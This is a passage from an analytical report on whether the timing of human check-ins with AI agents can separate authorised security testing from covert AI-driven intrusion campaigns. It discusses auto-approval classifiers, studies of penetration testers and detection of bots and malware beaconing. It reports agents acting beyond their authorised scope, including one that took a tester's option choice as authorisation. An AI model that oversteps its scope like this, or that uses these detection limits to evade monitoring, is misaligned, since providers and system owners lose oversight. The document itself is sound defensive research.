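Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code in response to this fatigue. Auto mode allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files, and any that the user's own rules permit. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. Everything else goes to the classifier, which uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to determine whether the user has authorised the action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, usually without a person stepping in.

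The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. At that rate, a legitimate session would average about 5,000 tool calls before mistaken blocks reached the limit of 20 that brings in a person, ignoring the separate limit of three blocks in a row. When Claude Code runs without an interactive window, it ends the process instead, because nobody is there to ask. The classifier is less reliable at catching real problems, and missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

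OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026 with Auto-review, a feature that sends Codex's approval requests to a reviewing agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that sessions in this mode stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual approval mode. The reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests. If it refuses one, the main agent must find a safer approach or stop and ask the user, according to OpenAI's documentation.

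A job that once produced 200 human approvals would therefore produce about one. To an analyst comparing a user's logs from before and after the switch, the user would seem to have suddenly stopped supervising the agent. The log could record the setting change, but it would no longer contain the reaction delays and refusals that showed how the user made decisions.

Other agent software never requests approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined whether applications that connect agents to outside tools request approval before destructive actions. The study paired 25 applications with destructive tools, and the application prompted the user in only 31.9% of all pairings. A missing approval often reflects a default that the developer chose and the user may never have noticed.

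### When people choose to check

People who don't answer prompts can supervise an agent in other ways. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, while 52.3% check the result at the end. Half set limits in advance, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and many evidently mix these approaches depending on the job. The most common reason for closer oversight was that a task was important or risky. Familiarity and deadlines led to less oversight. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they read none of the agent's output and only tested whether it ran.

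Some of this oversight does not appear in the log, because a person who watches the agent and finds nothing wrong has no reason to check in.

In the first study for *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including travel planning and invoice processing. Seven were unhappy with checking only at the end, because an early mistake could spoil everything after it. Checking every step was also unappealing, and one participant would rather have done the work personally. Participants usually checked whether the result was right, looked back through the steps for any error, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest.

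The researchers used this pattern to build a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time a task takes. In a second study, 48 people supervised agents both with these intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a check costs the user $c$ minutes and the agent makes $\lambda$ mistakes per minute on average, each of which spoils the work from that point until the next check. If the user checks every $T$ minutes, a mistake wastes about $T/2$ minutes, so the cost per minute of agent work is roughly:

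$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The best interval between checks is $T = \sqrt{2c/\lambda}$, where $c$ is the time a check takes and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the agent makes mistakes. If a check takes two minutes and the agent makes one mistake every four hours, the best interval is about 31 minutes. If a better model makes a quarter as many mistakes, the interval doubles to about 62 minutes. Sensible users should therefore check in less often as agents improve, and a gap that looked unusual with one model may be reasonable with its successor.

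### Work that runs unattended by design

Some jobs are best left to run without check-ins. Claude Code and Codex both support scheduled and background work. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes setups in which a coordinating agent takes tasks from a backlog or a schedule and a person steps in only when something fails. A programmer could leave such a system running overnight and review the changes in the morning. The log would show hours of agent activity followed by a burst of human input.

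Users can check in even less often on scheduled jobs. Anthropic found that some of the most autonomous activities on its API were routine checks on whether computer systems were running properly, automatic meeting reminders, and monitoring email for urgent business messages. All three scored below 2 out of 10 for risk. A person sets up such a job once and might not look at it again for weeks unless it raises an alert.

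Evaluations of AI models also often run unattended, even on harmless tasks such as programming problems, because human help would distort the results.

Public statistics on legitimate use leave out much of the activity of long-running agents. Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code turns cover only interactive sessions. Its later study of expertise also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of the total. The published norm of four turns per session therefore applies to interactive sessions, and there is no comparable baseline for overnight and scheduled work.

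### Permitted penetration tests

With the owner's permission, penetration testers attack a system to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their work is the closest legitimate counterpart to a covert intrusion, so how they check in on their agents is especially relevant.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed count of human interventions. The researchers matched 40 people in pairs by experience and gave one member of each pair access to Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to test the same simulated company network within an authorised scope. The researchers then used logs and screen recordings to identify each time one of the 20 people with AI assistance intervened in the agent's work.

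The testers intervened 1,131 times, an average of about 57 times each, or once every eight and a half minutes. In nearly half of these interventions (48.1%), they told the agent what to do next, and in 21.5% they restricted or stopped something it was doing. They approved a proposed action in only 17.1%, or roughly once every 50 minutes. These categories overlap because an intervention could have more than one purpose.

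Testers made 54.3% of their interventions in response to the agent and the rest on their own initiative. When the agent asked for direction, testers were about twice as likely to specify the next step as to approve what it proposed. Unprompted interventions were often meant to hold the agent back. For example, one tester stopped a slow attempt to guess passwords and sent the agent to other targets.

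Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent autonomously on the same network for the same length of time. It produced 22 valid findings, more than the average of 15.3 for testers with AI assistance, but never got past the outer part of the network, whereas 13 of the 20 assisted testers did. Since each approach had advantages, a legitimate tester might reasonably choose either. The logs of two authorised tests of the same system could therefore differ widely, with dozens of human interventions in one and none after the initial instruction in the other.

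Many of the testers with AI assistance acted outside the authorised scope despite being closely involved. Fifteen of the 20 did so at least once, compared with two of the 20 testers without AI assistance. In one case, the agent included an out-of-scope network among its proposed options, the tester selected it, and the agent treated that choice as authorisation. Even for a permitted test, a record of frequent human decisions is therefore weak evidence that the test stayed within its limits.

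The laboratory setting may have encouraged frequent intervention, since participants had a fixed eight-hour period and nothing else to do. The researchers also surveyed ordinary practice. Of 159 people who had used AI tools in penetration tests during the previous year, 69.2% said the work needed human intervention at key decision points. Another 14.5% reported frequent intervention, 3.1% continuous intervention and 13.2% none. Stopping for a person at key decisions, as an authorisation gate does, thus appears to be the most common arrangement among legitimate testers. Nearly all responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, and habits may differ elsewhere.

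Tools for this work are also becoming more autonomous. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two versions of PentestGPT, an AI penetration-testing system. The older version keeps a human in the loop, and the operator has to describe the screen to the model when a step needs a graphical interface. The newer version works autonomously. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes a system that needs no human intervention after someone enters the target's address.

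In a penetration test, the defenders sometimes approve the agent's actions. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), agents and professionals tested a live organisation's network. Its IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Those approvals are good evidence of authorisation, but they took place in the defenders' systems, which the agent's model provider would normally be unable to access.

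Providers do see the resulting activity. One of the most autonomous groups of tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, with an average autonomy score of 8.3 out of 10, involved gaining extra privileges and stealing credentials while posing as legitimate software development. Anthropic's label for the group refers to "red team" work, which means attacking a system with permission to test its defences, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions in its sample were evaluations. However, it could not tell from the tool calls alone which were tests and which were real operations.

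## Where has the timing of activity exposed abuse before?

Permitted and criminal tool calls can look identical, but an analyst can study when they happened without judging what they were for. For about two decades, researchers and security teams have used timing to find automated accounts on social media and infected computers on company networks, and to estimate where hacking groups work. Anthropic has also used it to help link accounts that were copying its models without permission. These cases involve other kinds of activity, so they are only indirect evidence of what a log of check-ins might reveal.

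### Bursts and long gaps in human activity

To recognise unusual timing, an analyst needs a model of normal timing. *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (Barabási, 2005) showed that people sent several emails in quick succession and then none for a long time. For one user in the data, the likelihood of a gap of length $\tau$ fell roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$, so gaps of around ten hours were about a tenth as likely as gaps of around one hour. This pattern does not fit a Poisson process, a common starting model in which events happen at random but at a constant average rate. In a Poisson process with an average gap of one hour, ten-hour gaps would be about 8,000 times less likely than one-hour gaps.

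Barabási argued that people do the most urgent task on their list first, so unimportant tasks can wait a very long time. In a simulation, this rule produced long waits even with only two tasks on the list. The long waits disappeared when the simulated person picked tasks at random. Someone supervising several agents might similarly answer an urgent request at once and leave a minor one for hours.

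*Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* argued that the $1/\tau$ pattern was an artefact of the analysis. In *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009) offered the simpler explanation that people sleep, keep working hours and take weekends off. In their model, the chance that someone starts writing emails depends on the hour and the day, and each start leads to a few more messages in quick succession. They tested it on 83 days of records from 394 university accounts. At the usual 5% significance level, the test rejected their model for one account and the $1/\tau$ pattern for 344. Their model had an advantage because it took each user's daily and weekly rhythm from the same data, but the test partly allowed for this.

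Goh and Barabási, in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, proposed a way to reduce such patterns to a single number. In the form that *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) gives, the burstiness $B$ depends on the mean gap between events, $m$, and the standard deviation of the gaps, $s$:

$$B = \frac{s - m}{s + m}$$

Perfectly regular events give $B = -1$, a Poisson process gives 0, and extremely bursty events approach 1. The table shows $B$ for three invented lists of gaps between check-ins.

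| Gaps in minutes | Mean $m$ | Standard deviation $s$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1, 2, 180, 4 | 32 | 66.2 | 0.35 |
| 30, 34, 30, 33, 31, 34 | 32 | 1.7 | −0.90 |
| 2, 3, 1, 2, 4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −0.40 |

The top two lists have the same number of check-ins over the same 192 minutes, but clearly different values of $B$. The bottom list is the top one without its three-hour gap. A single gap like that, such as a long lunch, is enough to move the score from fairly regular to bursty.

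The maximum possible $B$ is also lower for short lists. With $n$ gaps, $s$ can be at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ times $m$, when all but one of the gaps are zero. The highest possible $B$ is therefore 0.17 for three gaps, 0.38 for six and 0.94 for a thousand. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) proposes a corrected measure for this reason, and *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* (2026) proposes a different one that misses fewer bursty sequences. Corrections can make short and long lists more comparable, but six gaps still contain very little information.

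None of this research tried to detect abuse, and Malmgren and colleagues removed probable spammers and mailing lists before their analysis. The research does show that bursts and overnight gaps are normal in human activity. In a log of approvals, these patterns mean that the operator probably sleeps and has other things to do, but they don't distinguish criminals from legitimate programmers.

### Automated accounts on social media

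Detecting bots is easier, because software often posts in ways that people don't. Costa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015), in *RSC*, studied 20 million comment times from about 21,000 Reddit users and 16 million tweet times from about 6,800 Twitter users. They found four patterns:

- Some gaps were extremely long.
- Gaps clustered around two typical lengths, about a minute and about three hours on Twitter.
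- Gaps of about a day, or a whole number of days, were unusually common because people sleep at night.
- Long gaps tended to follow long gaps, and short gaps tended to follow short ones.

Their Rest-Sleep-and-Comment model reproduces all four by moving a simulated user between active, resting and sleeping states. In their comparison, the model by Malmgren and colleagues produced too few very long gaps and no link between one gap and the next, so it did not fit social media well, although it had worked for university email.

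To find bots, Costa and colleagues fitted their model to all users together. For each account, they used the model to generate as many artificial posting times as the account had real ones, sorted each set of gaps between posts by length, and added up the differences between the two sets. A large total suggested a bot, and they set the threshold using hand-labelled accounts.

On Twitter, the method could find more than 70% of the bots, and more than 94% of the accounts it flagged were bots. On Reddit, it found more than 47% of the bots, and over 96% of the accounts it flagged were bots. These are good results for a method that ignores what an account posts, but the samples were small. The labelled data included 64 Twitter bots and 37 Reddit bots, and the researchers used half for training. The Reddit test therefore had about 18 bots, and the method found roughly nine. The method also detected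 automation rather than harm, so it could flag a bot that posts weather forecasts as readily as one that posts scams.

Another approach is to compare the timing of different accounts. *Mining Temporal Activity Patterns On Social Media* (Chavoshi, 2018) found that closely matched timing is common among automated accounts, and describes a system called DeBot that was designed to detect it. Two people may both post at 9:03 by chance, but their posting times are unlikely to keep matching for weeks.

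The closest precedent for check-ins comes from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to determine which agents posted on their own and which had a person prompting them. The agents typically ran on software that woke them at fixed intervals of four hours or more, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human involvement. Li measured regularity with $s/m$, which can be converted directly to $B$, and classified agents with values below 0.5 ($B$ below −0.33) as autonomous and those with values above 1 ($B$ above 0) as human-influenced.

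Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous group, 54.8% fell into the human-influenced group, and 29.9% were in between. When the forum came back after a 44-hour outage, operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if people were closely involved with the irregular agents.

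Other evidence makes Li's method look less reliable. Timing was not significantly related to content markers such as promotional language, which Li had expected to reflect human influence too. The minimum of five posts is also very low. Five posts give only four gaps, so $s/m$ cannot exceed 2, and an agent with five posts could never be classed as "very irregular", however erratically it posted.

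*Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing, but their median gaps were under four minutes, and often under one, which strongly suggested automation. Li had counted only posts, partly because agents often comment in reaction to others, which makes their timing irregular. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other reasons an agent might act off schedule, including a mention by another user, a failed request that the software retries, and a laptop shutting down. Irregular timing is therefore weak evidence of a person, although regular timing around the clock is strong evidence of software. The same probably applies to approvals, where a script that answers every prompt after exactly five seconds would be easier to identify than a human.

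Timing also varies between agent products. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) tested AI agents that browse the web and found that Claude sent requests quickly and consistently, Gemini sent them slowly but evenly, and ChatGPT had the most variable gaps between requests. If a detector pools data from different products, a change of software could look like a change in behaviour.

### Malware that reports to its controller

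Malware on an infected computer often contacts its controller at regular intervals to show that it is ready for instructions, which security teams call beaconing. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) describes the basic test, which is to calculate the standard deviation of the gaps between the start times of successive connections. A low value suggests beaconing. The test works on encrypted traffic because it doesn't depend on what the messages contain.

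The main difficulty is that ordinary software does the same thing, for instance when it checks for updates. Hu, Jang and colleagues (2016) therefore built *BAYWATCH*, which filters out legitimate beaconing in eight steps, leaving the suspicious cases. They tested it on more than 30 billion web events collected over five months from a corporate network with over 130,000 devices. They concluded that it reliably exposed malicious beaconing that conventional security tools might overlook.

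*Global Analysis with Aggregation-based Beaconing Detection across Large Campus Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that looked for regular traffic on university networks. The networks contacted more than 500,000 internet domains a day, of which more than 15,000 had regular traffic, so timing alone removed up to 97% of the domains. The system also used each domain's history, its connections to other parts of the network and verdicts from antivirus engines to choose the roughly ten cases a day it sent to analysts.

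On a campus, devices come and go and some records are lost, so the traffic from any one machine may not look regular. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the traffic from all machines to the same server, because several regular signals are still regular when added together. This also helps catch malware that varies its timing to avoid detection.

Accuracy is hard to measure outside a laboratory. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* describes a system that used timing along with other signals and achieved a true detection rate of 98.33% on simulated attacks. For two months of real logs from a large company, the researchers had no complete record of which machines were infected, so they had to check results by hand with the company's security staff. A provider testing a detector based on approvals would have the same problem, because it knows only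 about the covert campaigns it has already found.

### Working hours

Besides revealing machines through beaconing, timing can give clues about the people behind an operation. The hours when a hacking group is active may suggest its time zone. Google Cloud's profile of APT40, an espionage group, places the group's activity around China Standard Time. This was one of several reasons for linking the group to China, along with its targets and technical traces. Together they supported only moderate confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Working hours could not have identified the country on their own, because Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and Western Australia share the same clock time.

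In another case, analysts used a hacking group's working hours to infer how its members were employed. The security company FireEye found that the Chinese group APT41 carried out operations matching national strategy during regular working hours and most of its financial crime after hours. FireEye called this circumstantial evidence that the crime was a sideline, according to TechNode (2019). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Cybercrime Moonlighting* explains that FireEye took the group to be contractors rather than military personnel or full-time employees.

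APT41 is an encouraging example because timing helped to distinguish two kinds of work by the same group. However, FireEye could already tell the operations apart by their targets, such as chip makers in one case and video game companies in the other, and the schedule then helped to explain how the two were related. Nobody showed that an analyst could have sorted the operations by timing alone.

Large samples can make location estimates quite precise. Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026), in *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, inferred the time zones of Reddit communities from the number of comments in each hour. They found that simply assuming activity is lowest at about 4 a.m. local time gave estimates correct to within an hour on average. A few thousand comments, or less than a month of activity, were enough for 95% of the best possible performance. The researchers studied communities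 rather than individuals partly because data from individuals are sparse and noisy, and one person who works nights could appear to live on another continent.

OpenAI has used working hours as evidence in an AI misuse case. Its *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that wrote sales pitches for a social media surveillance tool and debugged its code. The accounts were active during business hours in mainland China and sent prompts in Chinese. The volume and variety of the prompts also suggested that people were typing them by hand. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably originated in China and banned them, but it did not say that it had found them through their hours. Millions of people with legitimate jobs keep the same hours, so the accounts' activities, such as describing a tool to monitor calls for protests, were much better evidence of misuse.

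### Coordinated accounts in model copying

Developers often train a smaller AI model on the outputs of a more capable one, a method called distillation. It becomes illicit when a company secretly does this with a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

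Timing helped to connect some of these accounts. DeepSeek's traffic was synchronised across accounts that also had identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, where software spreads requests over many accounts to increase capacity and avoid detection. Each account might have looked ordinary by itself, but independent customers would be unlikely to have synchronised traffic and share payment methods.

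Anthropic also compared activity with outside events, matching the timing of MiniMax's campaign to MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Legitimate customers also try new models quickly, but this switch was stronger evidence of misuse because Anthropic was already watching these accounts. In a later campaign by Xiaomi, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, most of the activity began just as a free trial of one of Xiaomi's models was ending. Anthropic suspected that Xiaomi had used the trial to gather conversations that it could replay through Claude.

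None of these attributions depended on timing alone. For the first three campaigns, Anthropic cites internet addresses, request metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. The clearest sign of distillation was a huge volume of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable abilities. Anthropic has not published error rates for its detection systems or said how much those systems rely on timing.

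Resellers make coordinated traffic harder to interpret. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic later found that some accounts in a pool Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Shared timing in such a pool might identify the reseller without showing which customer was responsible.

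### What the successes had in common

The successful methods drew on many events. The data from Costa and colleagues averaged about 940 time stamps per Reddit user and 2,400 per Twitter user. The first three distillation campaigns averaged roughly 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, and Alibaba's later campaign peaked at around 850 per account in a single day. Malware that contacts its controller every ten minutes does so 144 times a day. By contrast, Anthropic estimated four to six critical human decisions in each GTG-1002 campaign.

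The methods also worked best at detecting automation or coordination, because people acting independently rarely produce the same patterns by accident. An agent makes enough tool calls for this kind of analysis, but their timing would mostly confirm that an agent is running, which the provider already knows. Approvals normally come from a person, so they may lack the regularity that exposes a bot or an infected computer. Detecting coordination looks more promising, for example if one operator approved actions across dozens of supposedly unrelated accounts within the same few minutes each day.

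## Can timing and frequency separate authorised work from a covert campaign?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the timing or frequency of approvals can separate permitted work from a covert campaign. Most campaigns would probably contain too few approvals for a reliable judgement. The most distinctive pattern, a person returning just before each escalation, also occurs in permitted security tests.

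### Why the published figures do not compare

The table sets Anthropic's figures for GTG-1002 beside figures for ordinary coding and permitted testing.

| Group | Figure | What it counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | 4–6 | Critical human decisions | A campaign, possibly lasting days |
| GTG-1002 | 1–4 hours | Agent's work around one review of 2–10 minutes | Five linked tasks |
| Anthropic staff, December 2025 | 3.3 on average | All human interventions | A session |
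| Claude Code users | 45 seconds (median) | Agent's work before it stopped | A turn |
| Permitted testers | 57 on average | All human interventions | An eight-hour test |

Whether attackers seem to supervise their agents more or less than other people do depends on the row of the table. GTG-1002's operators made four to six decisions, while Anthropic's staff intervened only 3.3 times. But the attackers' agent also worked for one to four hours with a single review, 80 to 320 times as long as the median turn.

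The first comparison is between a whole campaign and a single session. It also counts only critical decisions for the campaign but every kind of intervention for the session, so an operator who corrected the agent forty times during a campaign would still appear in the table with four to six decisions. If the campaign ran over 24 sessions, those decisions would average about 0.2 per session. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that build up over several sessions, includes a scenario with 25 messages spread over 24 sessions. Only four of the user's turns carry part of the attack, so most of the sessions contain none of it.

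The second comparison is between five of GTG-1002's tasks and one coding turn. GTG-1002's framework split its work into small jobs, so its individual turns may have been no longer than a programmer's, but Anthropic has not published their length. The attack figures are also two worked examples from one group, whereas the coding figures summarise a large population.

The approval rate in permitted tests is a closer match. The testers whom Yu and colleagues observed approved a proposed action 193 times in 160 hours, or about 1.2 times an hour. One review for every one to four hours of agent work is 0.25 to 1 an hour, roughly 20% to 80% of the testers' rate. The comparison is still loose because the 160 hours include the testers' own reading and typing, and their approvals covered many decisions smaller than whether to launch an attack.

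A proper comparison would need complete authorised and covert projects, carried out with the same product, settings and type of task. The logs would need to record when the agent was working, when each phase began and when a person acted. Researchers could then measure every project in the same unit, such as human decisions per hour of agent work. They would also need independent evidence of whether each project was authorised, and a sample of covert campaigns that was not limited to the most notable ones.

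Linking the parts of a project would be difficult. Anthropic's sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each, so it describes sessions better than whole projects. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers already divide their work between models and systems. They cite a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude, so each provider would have held only part of the record.

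### Usable features

With such data, an analyst could calculate five features from the times of check-ins.

| Feature | Definition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Time from one check-in to the next | Gets shorter when the agent works faster |
| Reply delay | Time from the agent's stop to the person's answer | Exists only if the agent stopped and waited |
| Human time share | Time spent reviewing or instructing, divided by elapsed time | Logs rarely show when someone was reading |
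| Time of day | Local hour of each check-in | Most people work by day, including attackers |
| Phase alignment | Share of check-ins that fall close to a change of phase | Someone has to identify the phases first |

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes, but does not test, two measures for organisations that run agents: how often consequential actions run without a recorded approval, and how soon a person cancels or reverses an action after it runs. Repeated quick reversals could mean that the automation keeps making mistakes or that someone is exploiting it, so an analyst would still have to find out which.

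The features also overlap. Someone who rarely checks in will usually have long gaps and a small time share. Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each feature would count much of the same evidence twice.

### How little a few check-ins reveal

If a log contains five check-ins and they follow a Poisson process, the 95% confidence interval for the average number in a period of that length is about 1.6 to 11.7. An average of 1.6 would produce five or more check-ins in only 2.5% of such periods, and an average of 11.7 would produce five or fewer equally rarely. The same log could therefore come from someone who normally checks in twice or eleven times in that period. Real check-ins tend to come in bursts, which makes the range wider.

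The likelihood ratio shows how much the gaps themselves could add. In a Poisson process the gaps are exponential, meaning that the chance of a check-in in the next minute is the same however long the person has been away. Let honest users check in at rate $h$ and attackers at a lower rate $a$. For a gap of length $t$ that ends in a check-in, counting the first gap from the start of the session, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is:

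$$\ln LR = \ln\frac{a}{h} + (h-a)t$$

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so an analyst can add up the results for successive gaps. The first term represents the check-in. If attackers check in at half the honest rate, an attacker is half as likely as an honest user to check in at any given moment, so each check-in adds $\ln(1/2)$, or −0.693, to the total. Negative values favour legitimate use.

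The second term represents the silence beforehand, which points towards misuse because attackers stay away longer. Their average gap is $1/a$, so the silence contributes $h/a - 1$ on average, which is $2 - 1$. The two terms together give the average evidence from one of an attacker's check-ins:

$$\ln\tfrac{1}{2} + 2 - 1 = 0.307$$

A natural-log value of 0.307 means that each check-in multiplies the odds of misuse by about 1.36. Five check-ins multiply the odds by about 4.6, and reaching a factor of 1,000 takes about 23. At four to six check-ins per campaign, an analyst would need roughly four to six campaigns already linked to the same operator.

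Those are averages, and chance has a large effect with only five gaps per person. An analyst who sorted people by whether their gaps fitted attackers or honest users better would mistake about 27% of attackers for honest users and about 18% of honest users for attackers.

The calculation is also very sensitive to the assumed difference between the two groups.

| Attackers' rate as a share of the honest rate | Average evidence per check-in | Effect of five check-ins on the odds | Check-ins needed for a factor of 1,000 |
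|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.027 | × 1.1 | 258 |
| 50% | 0.307 | × 4.6 | 23 |
| 20% | 2.391 | × 155,000 | 3 |

The rough comparison with permitted testers gave a range of 20% to 80%, so the number of check-ins needed could be anywhere from three to more than 250.

Attackers might check in at least as often as permitted testers. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, participants who intervened more tended to get better results. If the same is true of attacks, a skilled attacker has a practical reason to stay involved.

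### Differences between honest users

Honest users check in at different rates. In Anthropic's data, for example, expert and novice sessions differed by more than a factor of two in actions per prompt. The table uses one rate for all honest users, which makes a large difference in rates look more decisive than it is.

Suppose 80% of honest users check in at the full rate and the other 20% at the attackers' rate, which is half as high. The gaps of that 20% look exactly like an attacker's. For five typical gaps from an attacker, the likelihood ratio drops from 4.6 to 2.7:

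$$LR = \frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/4.6} \approx 2.7$$

The denominator averages over the two kinds of honest user. The gaps are as probable for the slower group as for an attacker, and 4.6 times less probable for the faster group.

Collecting more check-ins cannot raise the ratio above 5, because even perfect knowledge of a person's rate would leave a fifth of honest users indistinguishable from attackers. With 23 check-ins, the ratio is already about 5, compared with more than 1,000 when all honest users were alike. A ratio of 1,000 would be possible only if no more than one honest user in 1,000 worked at the attackers' rate.

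A provider could reduce this problem by comparing users who do similar work with similar settings, or comparing each user with their own past behaviour. Neither fully solves it, because penetration testers supervise their agents in very different ways, and an account created for an attack may have no history. An honest user's rate can also drop suddenly after a switch to automatic approval.

### Sessions with no check-ins

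A session with no check-ins after the first instruction has no reply delays or phase alignment to measure, and its only gap has not ended. The lack of check-ins is evidence, but its strength depends on how many an honest user would have made. Using the same 95% interval as before, a count of zero is consistent with a true average of up to about 3.7 check-ins.

Suppose honest users average four check-ins in the time available and attackers average two. The chance of seeing none is then 1.8% for an honest user and 13.5% for an attacker, a likelihood ratio of 7.4 in favour of misuse. But some legitimate work runs unattended by design. If a quarter of legitimate sessions are of this kind, the chance of an honest session having no check-ins rises to about 26% and the ratio falls to 0.5, which makes having no check-ins slight evidence against misuse.

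Attackers run unattended jobs too. If half of covert sessions were unattended, the ratio would rise again, to about 2.2. Nobody has published the share of unattended sessions for either authorised or covert work, so it is unclear whether an empty log should raise or lower suspicion.

The share of legitimate work that runs without a person involved is unlikely to be tiny. In Anthropic's API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some form of human involvement, leaving 27% without it. The share of sessions could be lower, because long-running agents contribute more tool calls, but the study also tended to overestimate human involvement. Permitted security tests can also run unattended. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, 14 of the 60 practitioners who mostly gave an agent a whole goal to pursue reported no human intervention.

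### Check-ins at escalation points

Phase alignment is the most promising of the five features because it can be convincing with very few events. Suppose the minutes around escalation points, such as those where GTG-1002 placed its authorisation gates, make up 10% of a project's running time. If check-ins happened at random times, the chance that all four check-ins in a log would fall within those minutes is $0.1^4$, or one in 10,000.

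An analyst could therefore rule out chance with some confidence. The pattern likely arose because the operator set up authorisation gates or because the agent chose to stop at those points and ask what to do, and neither is a sign of misuse.

Permitted testers work in much the same way. Among surveyed AI users, 69.2% reported intervention at key decision points. If the same share of permitted tests showed the pattern, the likelihood ratio could not exceed $1/0.692$, or about 1.4, even if every covert campaign showed it. Survey answers are only a rough substitute for logs, which might show differences that the question missed. But the pattern would have to be much rarer in permitted tests to be strong evidence of a covert campaign.

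The signal would be better at distinguishing covert campaigns from ordinary programming than from authorised security testing. If the pattern occurred in every covert campaign and in 2% of coding sessions, it would be 50 times as common in the campaigns. A detector could then be good at finding agents that were breaking into systems, but still not show whether the owners had agreed.

In the controlled experiment, where the work was permitted, the largest share of interventions, 30.6%, came after testers had broken into a system and were trying to extend the attack. Another 20.5% came during information gathering and 18.5% during reporting. In one case, the tester authorised the agent's proposal to test a route through the network's entry gateway. The agent confirmed that the route led to internal networks and used it to continue the attack. GTG-1002's operators faced much the same decision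 before letting their agent move further into a victim's network.

Review time is unlikely to separate the two either. Of the surveyed practitioners who used AI, 74.8% said they checked its output substantially before basing further testing on it. A careful tester could easily spend two to ten minutes reading findings, as GTG-1002's operators did before approving an attack.

### Automated, supervised or permitted

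Timing can help to show whether software carried out the work. It is less useful for showing whether a person was supervising the work, and least useful for showing whether the owner of the affected systems had permitted it.

Timing often makes software easy to recognise. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) describes automated mouse clicks lasting less than 10 milliseconds, whereas human clicks typically last 100 to 120 milliseconds and vary more. Slower activity is more ambiguous. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where agents can post jobs for people, and found one account that had posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. The study also looked for other signs of automation, such as reused templates, because a person can post through a program too.

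Defenders can work out which software is attacking them. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that required an attacking agent to write some text or wait on a slow connection. From the agent's responses, they identified its model from among 15 with about 90% accuracy, and its agent program from among four with 92%. An authorised tester using the same model and program would leave similar traces.

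It is harder to tell whether a person is supervising. Li's Moltbook study is the closest test, but its five-post minimum excluded 82% of the agents. Li also did not know any agent's true status, and so could not count errors directly.

Li relies mainly on the forum's 44-hour outage to validate the method, but interprets it in two conflicting ways. In one passage, Li notes that most of the early posters had irregular timing and concludes that human-operated agents came back first. In another, Li reports a high share of regular posters over the first few days and attributes it to scheduled agents resuming before people did. This conflict weakens the outage as evidence for the method.

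In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed three specialists about how to distinguish an AI acting on its own from one under human direction. All three were sceptical of timing as a main indicator. One pointed out that an agent with no deadline might split a large task into steps at an ordinary human pace, without trying to deceive anyone. These are three people's opinions about a different kind of threat, and they had no confirmed cases to draw on.

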